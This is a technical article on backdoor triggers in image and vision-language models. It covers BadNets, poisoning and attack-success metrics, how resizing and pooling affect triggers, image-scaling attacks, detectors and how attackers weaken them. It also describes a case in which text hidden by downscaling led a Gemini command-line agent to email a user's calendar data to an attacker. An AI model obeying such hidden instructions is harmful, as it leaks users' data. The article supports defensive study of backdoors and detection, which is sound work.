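# Low-frequency and block-structured backdoor triggers in image models: why they survive downsampling and how they are detected

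## Backdoors in image models and the language of spatial frequency

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model. The model behaves normally until an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it produces an output that an attacker chose in advance. In an image model, the trigger is a change to the picture, such as a sticker, a faint texture or a slight bend. Most vision systems shrink pictures before or while processing them, which tends to destroy the fine detail that many triggers depend on. Two kinds of trigger can survive the shrinking. Smooth triggers vary slowly across the image, and block triggers consist of uniform cells several pixels wide, as on a checkerboard.

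### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a detector of US traffic signs and a dataset of 8,612 images in three classes (stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs). The researchers added copies of stop signs to the training data, each with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign, and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, so a buyer who checked only the average would have little reason to reject it. Accuracy on speed-limit signs alone fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network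 classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The attack leaves the network's architecture and the usual training objective alone. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the total error, or loss *L*, over all the examples, and some of the examples are now poisoned:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}}L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{poisoned}}L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\tilde{y}_j)\Big]$$

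Here *x* is an image, *y* is its label, and the tilde marks a poisoned image or label. A large network has enough capacity to fit both sums, and the easiest way to fit the second is to predict the attacker's class whenever the trigger is present.

### Measuring a backdoor

The **poisoning rate** is the share of the training set that carries the trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) divides the number of poisoned images by the size of the final, mixed set, while *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) divides it by the size of the original set. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones, the rate is 9.1% by the first definition and 10% by the second. The difference hardly matters at low rates. The earlier experiments tabulated in *SoK* use rates from 0.5% to 50%.

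**Clean accuracy** is the model's accuracy on images without a trigger, and an attacker wants it to match that of an honest model. The **attack success rate** (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class *t*:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{number of triggered images, true class}\neq t,\ \text{classified as }t}{\text{number of triggered images, true class}\neq t}$$

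If the target class were included, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10% on ten equally large classes, because it would classify the target class correctly. The 90.3% for the yellow square covers only stop signs.

Attackers can poison data with or without false labels. In a mislabelled attack, like the one on the traffic signs, they add the trigger to images from other classes and label those images as the target class. Anyone who looks through the data may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. In a **clean-label attack**, they alter only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. This is harder to spot. It is also usually harder to carry out, because the network can learn those images from their genuine content and may ignore the trigger. The overall poisoning rate can understate how much of the target class is altered, so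 Guo and colleagues define a second rate within each class. With ten equal classes, altering 1% of the whole set in this way means altering 10% of the target class.

### Who can plant a trigger, and who can look for one

A data supplier has the least power, because they can release poisoned images on the internet and wait for somebody to collect them but do not run the training. A model supplier controls the data, the labels, the loss function and the final weights. This supplier need not be the original developer. The journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, describes weaknesses in two public model repositories that would have let an attacker substitute a backdoored model during a download.

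A fine-tuning service trains an existing model further on a customer's examples and returns the result, so it has a model supplier's freedom over only the last stage of training. Fine-tuning by the customer does not reliably remove a backdoor that is already there. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while its counterpart without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

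Defenders differ in what they can examine:

- A customer of a hosted model has the inputs and the outputs, and nothing else.
- A team that downloads a model also has its weights, but rarely the data behind them.
- A team that trains its own model on bought or scraped data has the inputs, the training data and the weights.

A defender's access determines which defences they can use. Filtering an image before classification requires only the input. Frequency inspection works on either inputs or training images, whichever the defender has. Trigger reconstruction, which searches for a small input change that forces one output, normally requires the model's weights.

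### Patches, overlays and warps

A **patch** replaces the pixels in one small region and leaves the rest alone; the yellow square is the usual example. An **overlay** changes pixels across the whole picture. The attacker either adds a faint pattern *v* to the image *x* or blends the two:

$$\tilde{x}=x+v\qquad\text{or}\qquad\tilde{x}=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda v$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. A **warp** adds no pattern at all. It moves the existing pixels by small distances, as if someone had printed the photograph on rubber and stretched it slightly. The attacker uses the same displacements for every image, but the change in brightness differs from picture to picture: it is large at edges and almost nil in a clear sky.

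The choice between a patch and a trigger that covers the whole image has practical consequences in current systems. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested several triggers on vision-language models, which take an image with a text prompt and answer in text. For attacks meant to make the model refuse to answer, with a poisoning rate of about 1%, it reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% for a patch and 97.3% for a blended overlay on LLaVA-1.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 5.2% and 64.3%. Covering the whole image is not sufficient for a high ASR, since a sinusoidal overlay reached only 0% and 14.0% on the same two models.

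### Where the image shrinks

Most systems resize a picture before the network receives it. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) compares the resizing rules of several commercial services. Anthropic caps both an image's long edge (at 2,576 pixels) and its number of tokens, the units in which the model handles an image, so a photo of 4000×3000 pixels reaches recent Claude models at 2212×1659. The default setting for the OpenAI models that Vohra and Xu tested keeps the same photo at full size, and the service that hosts the open model Qwen3.8-27B keeps it at almost exactly full size. A trigger made of fine detail would therefore reach those models intact.

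The network itself reduces the resolution further. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. If a filter moves two pixels at a time (a *stride* of two), the output has half as many positions in each direction. *Pooling* has the same effect by merging neighbouring positions into one. A vision transformer, the usual image encoder in vision-language models, instead cuts the image into square patches (unrelated to patch triggers) and turns each into a list of numbers. This step is called *patch embedding*.

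Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes each step in how one current open model processes an image. The user picks a maximum number of tokens, and at the 280-token setting the published rule resizes a square photo of any size to 768×768 pixels. The encoder divides this into a 48×48 grid of patches, each 16 pixels a side, then pools each 3×3 group, leaving 16×16 positions for the language model. The 4000×3000 photo from the previous comparison would become 912×672 pixels, less than a quarter of its original width. Other open models have grids of similar size. The figures for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 below come from *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), and those for Gemma 3 from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

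| Model | Image entering the encoder (pixels) | Patch grid | Grid entering the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336×336 | 24×24 | 24×24 |
| InternVL3.5, single view | 448×448 | 32×32 | 16×16 |
| Gemma 3 | 896×896 | 64×64 | 16×16 |
| Gemma 4, 280 tokens, square photo | 768×768 | 48×48 | 16×16 |

The model may retain finer detail than the last column suggests, because a coarser grid can carry more numbers at each position. For example, a 16-pixel colour patch in Gemma 4 contains 16×16×3 = 768 values, and the smaller of Gemma 4's two encoders represents each patch with 768 numbers, so this step need not discard any information.

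The handwritten-digit experiments in *BadNets* illustrate the same point for convolutional networks. The network reduced a 28×28 image to a 4×4 grid, yet when the trigger was one bright pixel, it failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered images in the single-target attacks. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. Those filters operate at full resolution, before any pooling, and later layers only have to pass on their response. A fine trigger is less likely to survive resizing at the input, which follows a fixed formula, because training cannot produce filters that detect the trigger before the resolution drops.

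### Stripes, transforms and the spectrum of a photograph

A picture of vertical stripes that shade gradually from dark to light and back eight times across its width has a **spatial frequency** of eight cycles per image width. Resizing the whole picture leaves that number unchanged, though each cycle covers 96 pixels in an image 768 pixels wide and 42 pixels in one 336 wide. Shrinking the picture lowers the Nyquist limit, the highest frequency that the pixels can represent, which is half the number of pixels across.

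Any image is a sum of striped patterns like this one, with different frequencies, directions and strengths. The **discrete Fourier transform** computes how much of each pattern the image contains. For a greyscale image of *N*×*N* pixels, with *x*(*m*,*n*) the brightness in column *m* and row *n*, it is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N}$$

where *u* and *v* are the numbers of cycles across and down. Each *F*(*u*,*v*) is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the stripes, its angle gives their position, and the square of the magnitude is the power at that frequency.

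The transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so an added overlay contributes the same terms to the spectrum of every image. An attacker can therefore concentrate an overlay in a few chosen frequencies. A patch offers less choice because the smaller it is, the more widely its energy spreads across frequencies, and a change to a single pixel contributes equally at every frequency. A warp makes no fixed contribution, since the change depends on the image.

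The **discrete cosine transform** does a similar job with cosine waves only:

$$C(u,v)=a_u a_v\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)u}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)v}{2N}$$

The factors *a* only set the scale. The coefficients are real numbers, and index *u* corresponds to *u*/2 cycles across the image. The Fourier transform treats the picture as a repeating tile, so if the left edge is bright and the right edge is dark, the jump where they meet adds high frequencies that are not in the scene. The cosine transform avoids this jump by treating the picture as mirrored at its borders. JPEG compression applies the cosine transform to blocks of 8×8 pixels.

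A **low-pass filter** keeps slow variation and suppresses fast variation. In terms of the Fourier transform it multiplies each component by a factor *H*:

$$F_{\text{filtered}}(u,v)=H(u,v)\,F(u,v)$$

with *H* near 1 at low frequencies and near 0 at high ones. Blurring is the familiar case: averaging each pixel with its neighbours has almost no effect on a broad stripe and flattens a narrow one.

Photographs of ordinary scenes have a characteristic spectrum. On average, the power *P* of a component falls roughly as one over the square of its frequency *f*:

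$$P(f)\propto\frac{1}{f^{2}}$$

A component at 64 cycles per image width thus has about one sixty-fourth the power of one at 8 cycles. The law holds for averages over many photographs; individual pictures deviate from it, and screenshots or pages of text can deviate a lot. The number of components in a band quadruples each time its frequencies double, which exactly offsets the fall in power per component, so the band from 1 to 2 cycles carries about as much total power as the band from 192 to 384. In an image 768 pixels wide, a filter that removed everything above 192 cycles would delete three quarters of the components but only about an eighth of the power, not counting average brightness. A defender can therefore filter out fine triggers with modest damage to the picture. A smooth trigger shares its few low frequencies with the photograph's strongest components, so a filter that removed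 it would also remove much of the scene.

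## What resizing and pooling do to a repeating pattern

Saying that a trigger survives shrinking can mean either that its pattern is still present in the smaller image or that the model still responds to it. Ordinary resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, with weights that depend only on the method and the image sizes. An overlay added to the pixel values therefore shrinks to the same small pattern on every photograph, apart from rounding and clipping at the ends of the brightness scale. An auditor can see what remains of the pattern by resizing a picture with and without the trigger and subtracting one result from the other. Only a test on the model can show whether it responds to what remains.

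How strongly the network responds to the trigger depends heavily on when the resizing happens. If the same resizing runs in training and in use, the shrunken trigger may be weaker than the original or have a different frequency, but the network can still learn it because it is the same in every poisoned image. If a defender adds resizing only at test time, the network receives a weakened copy of a pattern that it learned at full strength. Halving the image also shortens a wave from 16 pixels per cycle to eight, and a filter trained on the longer wave may respond poorly to the shorter one. Enlarging the image to its original size restores the 16 pixels but not the lost amplitude. How far the ASR falls varies with the model, and experiments on input filtering measure it directly.

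### Averaging a wave

Take a row of *N* pixels that contains a wave of *f* cycles with amplitude *A*:

$$x(m)=A\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f m}{N}+\varphi\right),\qquad m=0,\dots,N-1$$

where φ sets the position of the wave. The simplest way to shrink the row is to replace each group of *s* neighbouring pixels with their average. This leaves *N*/*s* pixels, so the Nyquist limit falls from *N*/2 to *N*/(2*s*).

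To find the new amplitude, write the cosine as the real part of a complex exponential. The sum over one group is then a geometric series:

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=0}^{s-1}e^{2\pi i f j/N}=\frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{1-e^{2\pi i f s/N}}{1-e^{2\pi i f/N}}$$

Since the magnitude of 1 − *e*^(*iθ*) is 2|sin(*θ*/2)|, averaging multiplies the amplitude by the gain

$$G=\frac{|\sin(\pi f s/N)|}{s\,\sin(\pi f/N)}$$

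and also shifts the wave slightly. The averages still follow a wave of *f* cycles. If *f* lies below the new limit, that is the end of the matter. If *f* lies above it, the smaller row has too few pixels to represent *f* cycles, and its values coincide with those of a slower wave. This is aliasing. The false frequency equals the distance from *f* to the nearest multiple of the new width *N*/*s*.

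As an example, suppose a row of 32 pixels contains a wave with an amplitude of 20 and six cycles, the frequency of a well-known sinusoidal trigger. Averaging pairs leaves 16 pixels, which can represent at most eight cycles. The wave therefore keeps its frequency, and the gain of 0.83 reduces its amplitude to about 16.6. Averaging groups of four leaves eight pixels and a limit of four cycles. The wave exceeds that limit, so it appears at 8 − 6 = 2 cycles, with a gain of 0.32 and an amplitude of about 6.4. The table applies the same formula to other frequencies, and its values are calculated, not measured.

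| Cycles in the 32-pixel row (amplitude 20) | After averaging pairs (16 pixels) | After averaging fours (8 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 at 1 cycle | 19.5 at 1 cycle |
| 3 | 19.1 at 3 cycles | 15.9 at 3 cycles |
| 6 | 16.6 at 6 cycles | 6.4 at 2 cycles (false) |
| 10 | 11.1 at 6 cycles (false) | 4.3 at 2 cycles (false) |
| 14 | 3.9 at 2 cycles (false) | 3.6 at 2 cycles (false) |

Averaging weakens patterns gradually as their frequency rises past the Nyquist limit. At the limit, it still passes between 64% and 71% of the amplitude, depending on *s*, and the gain first reaches zero at twice the limit. Between those two frequencies, a weakened pattern remains but appears at a false frequency. A network trained on shrunken images can learn this false pattern as readily as a true one, but the match is much poorer if the network learned six cycles at full size and then receives two faint ones.

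In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical gains multiply. A diagonal wave with six cycles in each direction would keep 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69 of its amplitude when the image's width and height are halved, and about a tenth when they are quartered. The same formula applies to block triggers, but their sharp edges add a series of higher frequencies to the main one.

A row of 32 pixels is an extreme case, because six cycles are already close to its limits. When a picture 896 pixels wide is shrunk to 224, a wave of six cycles keeps an amplitude of 19.98 out of 20. A wave of 200 cycles would keep about 2.6 and would appear at a false frequency of 24 cycles. A trigger's survival depends on its number of cycles relative to the width of the smaller image, so the same trigger may be low enough in frequency to survive at one model's input size and marginal at another's.

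### Nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and area resizing

Few systems simply average groups of pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, describe the common resizing methods in one framework. A window of weights, called the kernel, moves across the source image in steps of *s*, the ratio of the old width to the new. At each stop it produces one output pixel. The methods differ in the width of the kernel and in the weights:

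- Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the one source pixel closest to each stop.
- Bilinear resizing takes the two closest pixels in each direction and weights them by their closeness.
- Bicubic resizing takes four in each direction and weights them with a cubic curve, which goes slightly negative at the outer pixels.
- Area resizing takes all the pixels in the step and weights them equally, as in the calculation above.

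Quiring and colleagues inspected the source code of three imaging libraries and found that resizing methods with the same name could behave differently. In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the bilinear kernel was two pixels wide and the bicubic kernel four, however much the image shrank. Pillow widened both in proportion to *s*. Widening the kernel, an option usually called anti-aliasing in resizing functions, filters out high frequencies before the resolution drops. For bilinear resizing, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2022) report in *A Robust Image Steganographic Scheme against General Scaling Attacks* that each output pixel depends on a 2×2 block without anti-aliasing, and with it on a 4×4 block at half size or an 8×8 block at quarter size.

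Plain bilinear halving is the same operation as averaging pairs. On the usual pixel grid, which Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, sets out, the centre of source pixel *n* lies at *n* − ½, and the centre of output pixel *i* falls at the source position

$$\left(i-\tfrac12\right)s$$

For *s* = 2 the position is 2*i* − 1, midway between the centres of source pixels 2*i* − 1 and 2*i*, so each gets a weight of one half. In two dimensions the output is the average of a 2×2 block. For larger *s* the output is no longer a block average. For *s* = 4 the position is 4*i* − 2, midway between the inner two pixels of each group of four. Plain bilinear resizing averages those two and skips the outer two, so it uses four of the 16 pixels in each 4×4 block. When *s* is an odd whole number, the position falls exactly on a pixel centre, and plain bilinear resizing copies that pixel, as nearest-neighbour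 resizing does.

The next table gives calculated values for each method applied to the six-cycle wave of amplitude 20, ignoring the borders of the row. The bicubic values use the common Catmull–Rom weights, and other cubic kernels give slightly different results.

| Method | Pixels used along the row, halving / quartering | Halving: amplitude at 6 cycles | Quartering: amplitude at 2 cycles (false) |
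|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 / 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Bilinear, plain | 2 / 2 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Bicubic, plain | 4 / 4 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Area | 2 / 4 | 16.6 | 6.4 |
| Bilinear, anti-aliased | 4 / 8 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Bicubic, anti-aliased | 8 / 16 | 15.2 | 1.3 |

Plain methods barely weaken the false wave. Their kernels cover the same few neighbouring pixels at any ratio, so its amplitude is the same after quartering as after halving. Anti-aliasing removes most of the false wave, and area resizing falls in between because equal weights make a crude low-pass filter. None of these methods weakens a trigger much if it is smooth relative to the output. When an image containing a six-cycle trigger shrinks from 896 to 224 pixels, every method in the table leaves an amplitude of at least 19.9.

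The choice of library can therefore determine whether a fine trigger reaches the model, but it hardly affects a smooth one. According to Lohn, TensorFlow and OpenCV did not apply anti-aliasing by default in 2020, and PyTorch's standard image tools were safer because they relied on Pillow. Defaults change between versions, so an audit needs the exact library, version and settings of the deployed system. Training with one library and deploying with another also changes the amplitude of any trigger, possibly without the team noticing.

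### Pooling and patch embedding

Pooling inside a network follows the same arithmetic as resizing, but it acts on feature maps, which are the outputs of earlier filters. These filters can change a pattern's frequency before pooling reduces the resolution.

Suppose a trigger consists of vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately 20 levels brighter and 20 levels darker than the picture. Averaging each pair of horizontally adjacent pixels at the input cancels the stripes, and no later layer can recover them.

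Now suppose the image enters the network at full size. A first-layer filter subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour, which gives 40, −40, 40, −40 along the row. A rectifier usually comes next, replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving 40, 0, 40, 0. Average pooling over pairs then gives 20 at every position, while max pooling keeps the larger of each pair and gives 40. The fastest possible pattern has become a constant, which further pooling preserves. Without the rectifier, average pooling would have given zero again. The first-layer filters that responded to the one-pixel trigger in *BadNets* play a similar role.

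The same filter is of little use against a smooth trigger. A wave with six cycles in 896 pixels and an amplitude of 20 changes the difference between neighbouring pixels by at most about 0.8 levels, which the texture of most photographs would mask. To detect the wave, a network must compare regions far apart, which deeper layers can do because each of their positions covers a larger part of the image. Pooling helps by bringing distant regions closer together, and the gain formula implies that it barely weakens a slow wave.

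Aliasing can also occur within the network. If the subtracting filter moves two pixels at a time, it produces 40 at every position when the stripes line up with its steps. If the stripes shift by one pixel, it produces −40, which the rectifier turns into zero. A filter with the opposite signs would respond to the shifted stripes, but the network has to learn it. Some architectures blur each feature map slightly before reducing its resolution, which makes the response depend less on alignment. Blurring would not remove the constant activation in the stripe example, because it leaves constant values unchanged.

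A vision transformer's patch embedding multiplies the pixels of each patch by learned weights, so it has no built-in averaging. Stripes that repeat every 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels line up the same way in each of Gemma 4's 16-pixel patches, so they add the same numbers to every patch's embedding, even without a rectifier. Stripes that repeat every five pixels line up differently from patch to patch, so the encoder has to recognise several versions of the pattern.

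A smooth wave reaches the encoder mainly as a change in brightness between patches. If the wave repeats six times across Gemma 4's 768-pixel input, each cycle spans eight patches. This is well within the limit of 24 cycles for a grid 48 patches wide. Averaging that grid in 3×3 groups would leave about 80% of the wave's amplitude. This figure is only a rough guide, because the pooling comes after many layers that mix information between patches and can re-encode the pattern.

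### Content that appears only after resizing

Smooth triggers are present at both sizes. An **image-scaling attack** hides a picture that is hard to see at full size and becomes clear when the image shrinks. It depends on the skipped pixels. For a kernel *w* pixels wide, the share of source pixels that affects the result is at most

$$\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)^{2}$$

Plain bilinear resizing at a ratio of eight uses only one pixel in 16. An attacker who alters only those pixels controls the small image, while a person looking at the full-size image still sees the original scene in the other 15. Quiring and colleagues describe this as targeted aliasing, because the scattered changes form a high-frequency pattern that resizing turns into a false low-frequency one, which is the hidden picture. The attacker has to know the resizing method and the output size but doesn't need to know anything about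 the model.

Lohn measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 2000×2000 pixels, each containing a different hidden photograph designed to appear when the image is resized to 299×299. At that ratio, bilinear resizing without anti-aliasing uses at most about 9% of the pixels. The classifier InceptionV3, which takes 299×299 images, gave the hidden photograph's label 86.6% of the time, close to its normal accuracy of 86.9%. With anti-aliasing, it gave that label only 0.3% of the time. Anti-aliasing lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points, and it can be far slower on large images. Output size also mattered. VGG16, which takes 224×224 images, almost never recognised the hidden photographs, although fragments of them cut its accuracy on the visible ones from 71.3% to 34.3%.

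Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the method to hide a backdoor trigger, a black square in the lower left corner. They enlarged the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10 to 256×256 pixels, then shrank them again with TensorFlow's bilinear resizing. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the ASR was almost perfect, and hiding the square did not reduce it, whether they hid it only in test images or in the training images as well. By hiding it in the training images, an attacker could conceal the square from anyone checking the data and later activate the backdoor with a visible object in front of a camera. The square's high contrast left some noise in the corner that a careful viewer might notice. A faint overlay spread across the whole image left much less trace.

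Resizing that uses every pixel removes the conditions for such an attack. In a study with 36 participants, Quiring and colleagues found that most people missed the hidden picture in images made for OpenCV or TensorFlow once the scaling ratio exceeded five. Participants always noticed it in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the wide kernels forced the attacker to alter so much of the source. The researchers also designed two attacks against area resizing. Both always produced the desired small image, but they overwrote most of the original and left the hidden picture visible every time. Choosing the most similar source image for each target did not help enough. Where area resizing is impractical, the researchers propose replacing each pixel that the kernel uses with the median of its unused neighbours, which restored the original classification for at least 99.6%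 of attack images.

These results concern an attacker who exploits the resizing step alone. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) combined weaknesses in resizing with weaknesses in the model behind it and found most existing defences ineffective against the combination. Area resizing also offers no protection against smooth triggers. It suppresses scattered altered pixels by averaging them with many unaltered ones, but a slow wave has nearly the same value across each group of averaged pixels, so averaging barely changes it.

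### Detecting a scaling attack

Prevention protects the model but does not reveal that someone has tampered with a dataset. To detect tampering, a defender can shrink an image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. An ordinary photograph comes back slightly blurred, while an attack image comes back as a different picture. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combines this check with two others. One replaces each pixel with the darkest in its neighbourhood, which tends to expose the hidden picture, and the other counts bright points in the image's frequency spectrum. The paper reports an accuracy of 99.9% when the defender knows the attack algorithm and 99.8% otherwise.

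Small triggers are much harder to detect because the picture comes back from the round trip almost unchanged except in one corner. Quiring and Rieck tested two versions of the round-trip comparison, one based on brightness histograms and the other on where each brightness level occurs, and neither reliably detected the hidden black square. For a faint overlay across the whole image, the histogram version caught 94.5% of altered images with 1% false alarms, but its detection rate dropped substantially once the researchers matched the histograms in advance.

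*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) gives the most thorough comparison of detection methods. A scaling attack alters pixels at a regular spacing, which produces peaks in the spectrum at multiples of the number of output pixels. For an output 224 pixels wide, the peaks are near 224, 448 and so on. Checking only those positions gave 99.9% to 100% accuracy when the attacker replaced the whole downscaled image. Counting peaks anywhere in the spectrum, as Kim and colleagues had done, performed no better than chance, because ordinary photographs of regular objects such as radiator grilles also have peaks.

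The better of the two peak-based methods detected the small black square with 89.8% accuracy and a multicoloured square with 78.8%, assuming the attacker does not know about the detector. When Quiring and colleagues reduced the peaks to a fifth of their strength, accuracy on the black square fell to 48.5%, and the backdoor worked as well as before. They argue that pixel-based checks are harder to evade because enlarging an image uses all of its pixels and would keep any hidden content. This argument is convincing for whole-image attacks, but the best pixel-based method reached only 76.4% accuracy on small triggers. The researchers acknowledge that spreading a trigger over several regions might defeat this method, but they did not test it.

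### Scaling attacks on deployed systems

The technique has since been used against vision-language models, with hidden text in place of a hidden picture. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated it on several Google products, including the Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant, and on the agent service Genspark. In the command-line attack, a user uploaded an image that looked harmless, but shrinking it revealed instructions that led the model to email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The attack also relied on a configuration that approved every tool call automatically. None of these models had a backdoor, but the demonstration shows that production systems still used exploitable resizing five years after the defences appeared.

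Trail of Bits sent each system test images of checkerboards, concentric circles and stripes and examined the distortions to identify its resizing method. Auditors can use the same approach to learn which frequencies reach a hosted model. The company recommends limiting the size of uploads rather than relying on a supposedly safe resizing method. If images must be shrunk, it recommends showing users the image that the model receives. This advice is stricter than recommending area resizing, and it suits a service whose owner may not control every library in the image-processing chain. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) gives a further reason for caution. It reports a success rate of 84.5% for images adjusted step by step according to the responses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

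Shrinking an image can reveal hidden text even when the resizing kernel skips no pixels. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 images in which broad letter shapes blend into busy textures such as foliage or woven fabric. They shrank these from 512 to 64 pixels with a Lanczos kernel, which is smooth and wider than the bicubic one. At this ratio, the Lanczos kernels in both OpenCV and Pillow cover every source pixel, so shrinking probably revealed the letters by removing the texture while preserving the letters' low frequencies. On average, four commercial models failed to report the text at full size but reported it after shrinking in 58.75% of cases. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 pixels and 5.60% at 336, so the effect is largely confined to images much smaller than current models normally receive.

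Zhao and colleagues found that generic changes to the input gave little protection. Their detector, which checks whether an image yields consistent content at several sizes, cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. Against attackers who had adapted to it once, it cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. A smooth backdoor trigger would probably pass both this check and the round-trip comparison, because it looks nearly the same at every size.

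## Smooth triggers from sinusoids to optimised low-frequency patterns

A smooth trigger has most of its energy, the sum of the squared strengths of its component waves, in low spatial frequencies. Which frequencies count as low depends on how much the system shrinks the image. A practical cutoff is the Nyquist limit of the smallest version. For an image 32 pixels wide, that limit is 8 cycles per image width after halving and 4 after quartering. The table applies this cutoff to five patterns. Its values are calculated, exclude average brightness, and count only components below the limit both horizontally and vertically.

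| Pattern on a 32-pixel-wide image | Energy below 4 cycles | Energy below 8 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp, dark on the left and bright on the right | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sinusoid of six cycles | 0% | 100% |
| White square of 4×4 pixels | 52% | 85% |
| The same square after a Gaussian blur (standard deviation 2 pixels) | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Typical photograph, by the 1/*f*² law | about 54% | about 77% |

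The ramp is clearly smooth. Its values come from the cosine transform. The Fourier transform would put only 83% of its energy below four cycles, because it also counts the jump between opposite edges. The sinusoid is smooth if the image is halved, but not if it is quartered. The square has only about half of its energy below four cycles, but blurring makes it smooth.

The photograph is the least obvious case. A faint photograph blended over the image is not smooth by default, since it has the same broad spectrum as the picture underneath. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found strong high frequencies in images with blended triggers and attributed them to larger differences between neighbouring pixels when two unrelated pictures combine. For unrelated pictures, however, the average powers add with squared weights. If *P*ₓ is the power of the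 original at some frequency and *P*ᵥ that of the blended picture, then

$$P_{\text{blend}}=(1-\lambda)^2P_x+\lambda^2P_v$$

which exceeds *P*ₓ only where *P*ᵥ is more than (2 − λ)/λ times as large. With λ = 0.2, that means nine times. If the attacker adds the second picture without dimming the first, two equally powerful pictures give a rise of only 4%. One ordinary photograph has no ninefold excess over another on average. The picture that Zeng and colleagues blended in was a Hello Kitty cartoon, and its hard outlines are a likelier source of the high frequencies. Whether a blended picture makes a smooth trigger therefore depends on the picture.

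### A ramp on digits and a sinusoid on traffic signs

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, used two smooth overlays in clean-label attacks. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, they used a ramp. For 16 classes of German traffic signs, resized to 32×32 pixels, they used the sinusoid of six cycles:

$$v_{\text{ramp}}(i,j)=\frac{j\Delta}{m}\qquad\qquad v_{\text{sin}}(i,j)=\Delta\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi jf}{m}\right)$$

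Here *i* is the row, *j* the column, *m* the number of columns, Δ the amplitude and *f* the number of cycles. Both patterns vary only from left to right.

The researchers matched each pattern to its background. MNIST digits stand on an almost uniform dark field, where a slow ramp is hard for a person to see and easy for a network to detect. In their tests on traffic signs, the network had difficulty detecting a ramp, probably because the slowest and strongest variation in the scene masks it. In photographs, a component at six cycles has on average about one thirty-sixth the power of a component at one cycle, so the scene masks the sinusoid less.

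On MNIST, Barni and colleagues added a ramp of amplitude 30 to between 20% and 40% of the target class's training images. This is about 2% to 4% of the whole training set, since the ten classes are similar in size. At test time, they added ramps of amplitude 30, 40, 60 and 80 to images of all the other digits. The table gives the ASR at amplitudes 30 and 80.

| Share of target class poisoned | Target 2 | Target 4 | Target 7 | Target 9 |
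|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 77% → 93% | 23% → 44% | 28% → 55% | 67% → 89% |
| 0.3 | 71% → 92% | 67% → 90% | 49% → 87% | 73% → 92% |
| 0.4 | 85% → 97% | 69% → 92% | 70% → 90% | 91% → 99% |

The stronger test signal raised the ASR in every case, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points, but it could not make up for too little poisoning. When only a fifth of the fours carried the ramp, even an amplitude of 80 gave an ASR of only 44%, and the attack weakened rapidly below that share. The rates for target 2 fell slightly as the poisoned share rose from 0.2 to 0.3, so differences of a few points probably reflect chance in training. Accuracy on clean digits stayed above 97% throughout.

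Because the labels are correct, the strokes of a poisoned four already identify its class, and the ramp is only supporting evidence. When the ramp appears on a seven, it has to outweigh the seven's strokes, and a larger amplitude increases its contribution. An attacker can therefore keep the pattern faint in training data that people may inspect and use a stronger one later, although the stronger pattern is easier for a monitor of incoming images to detect.

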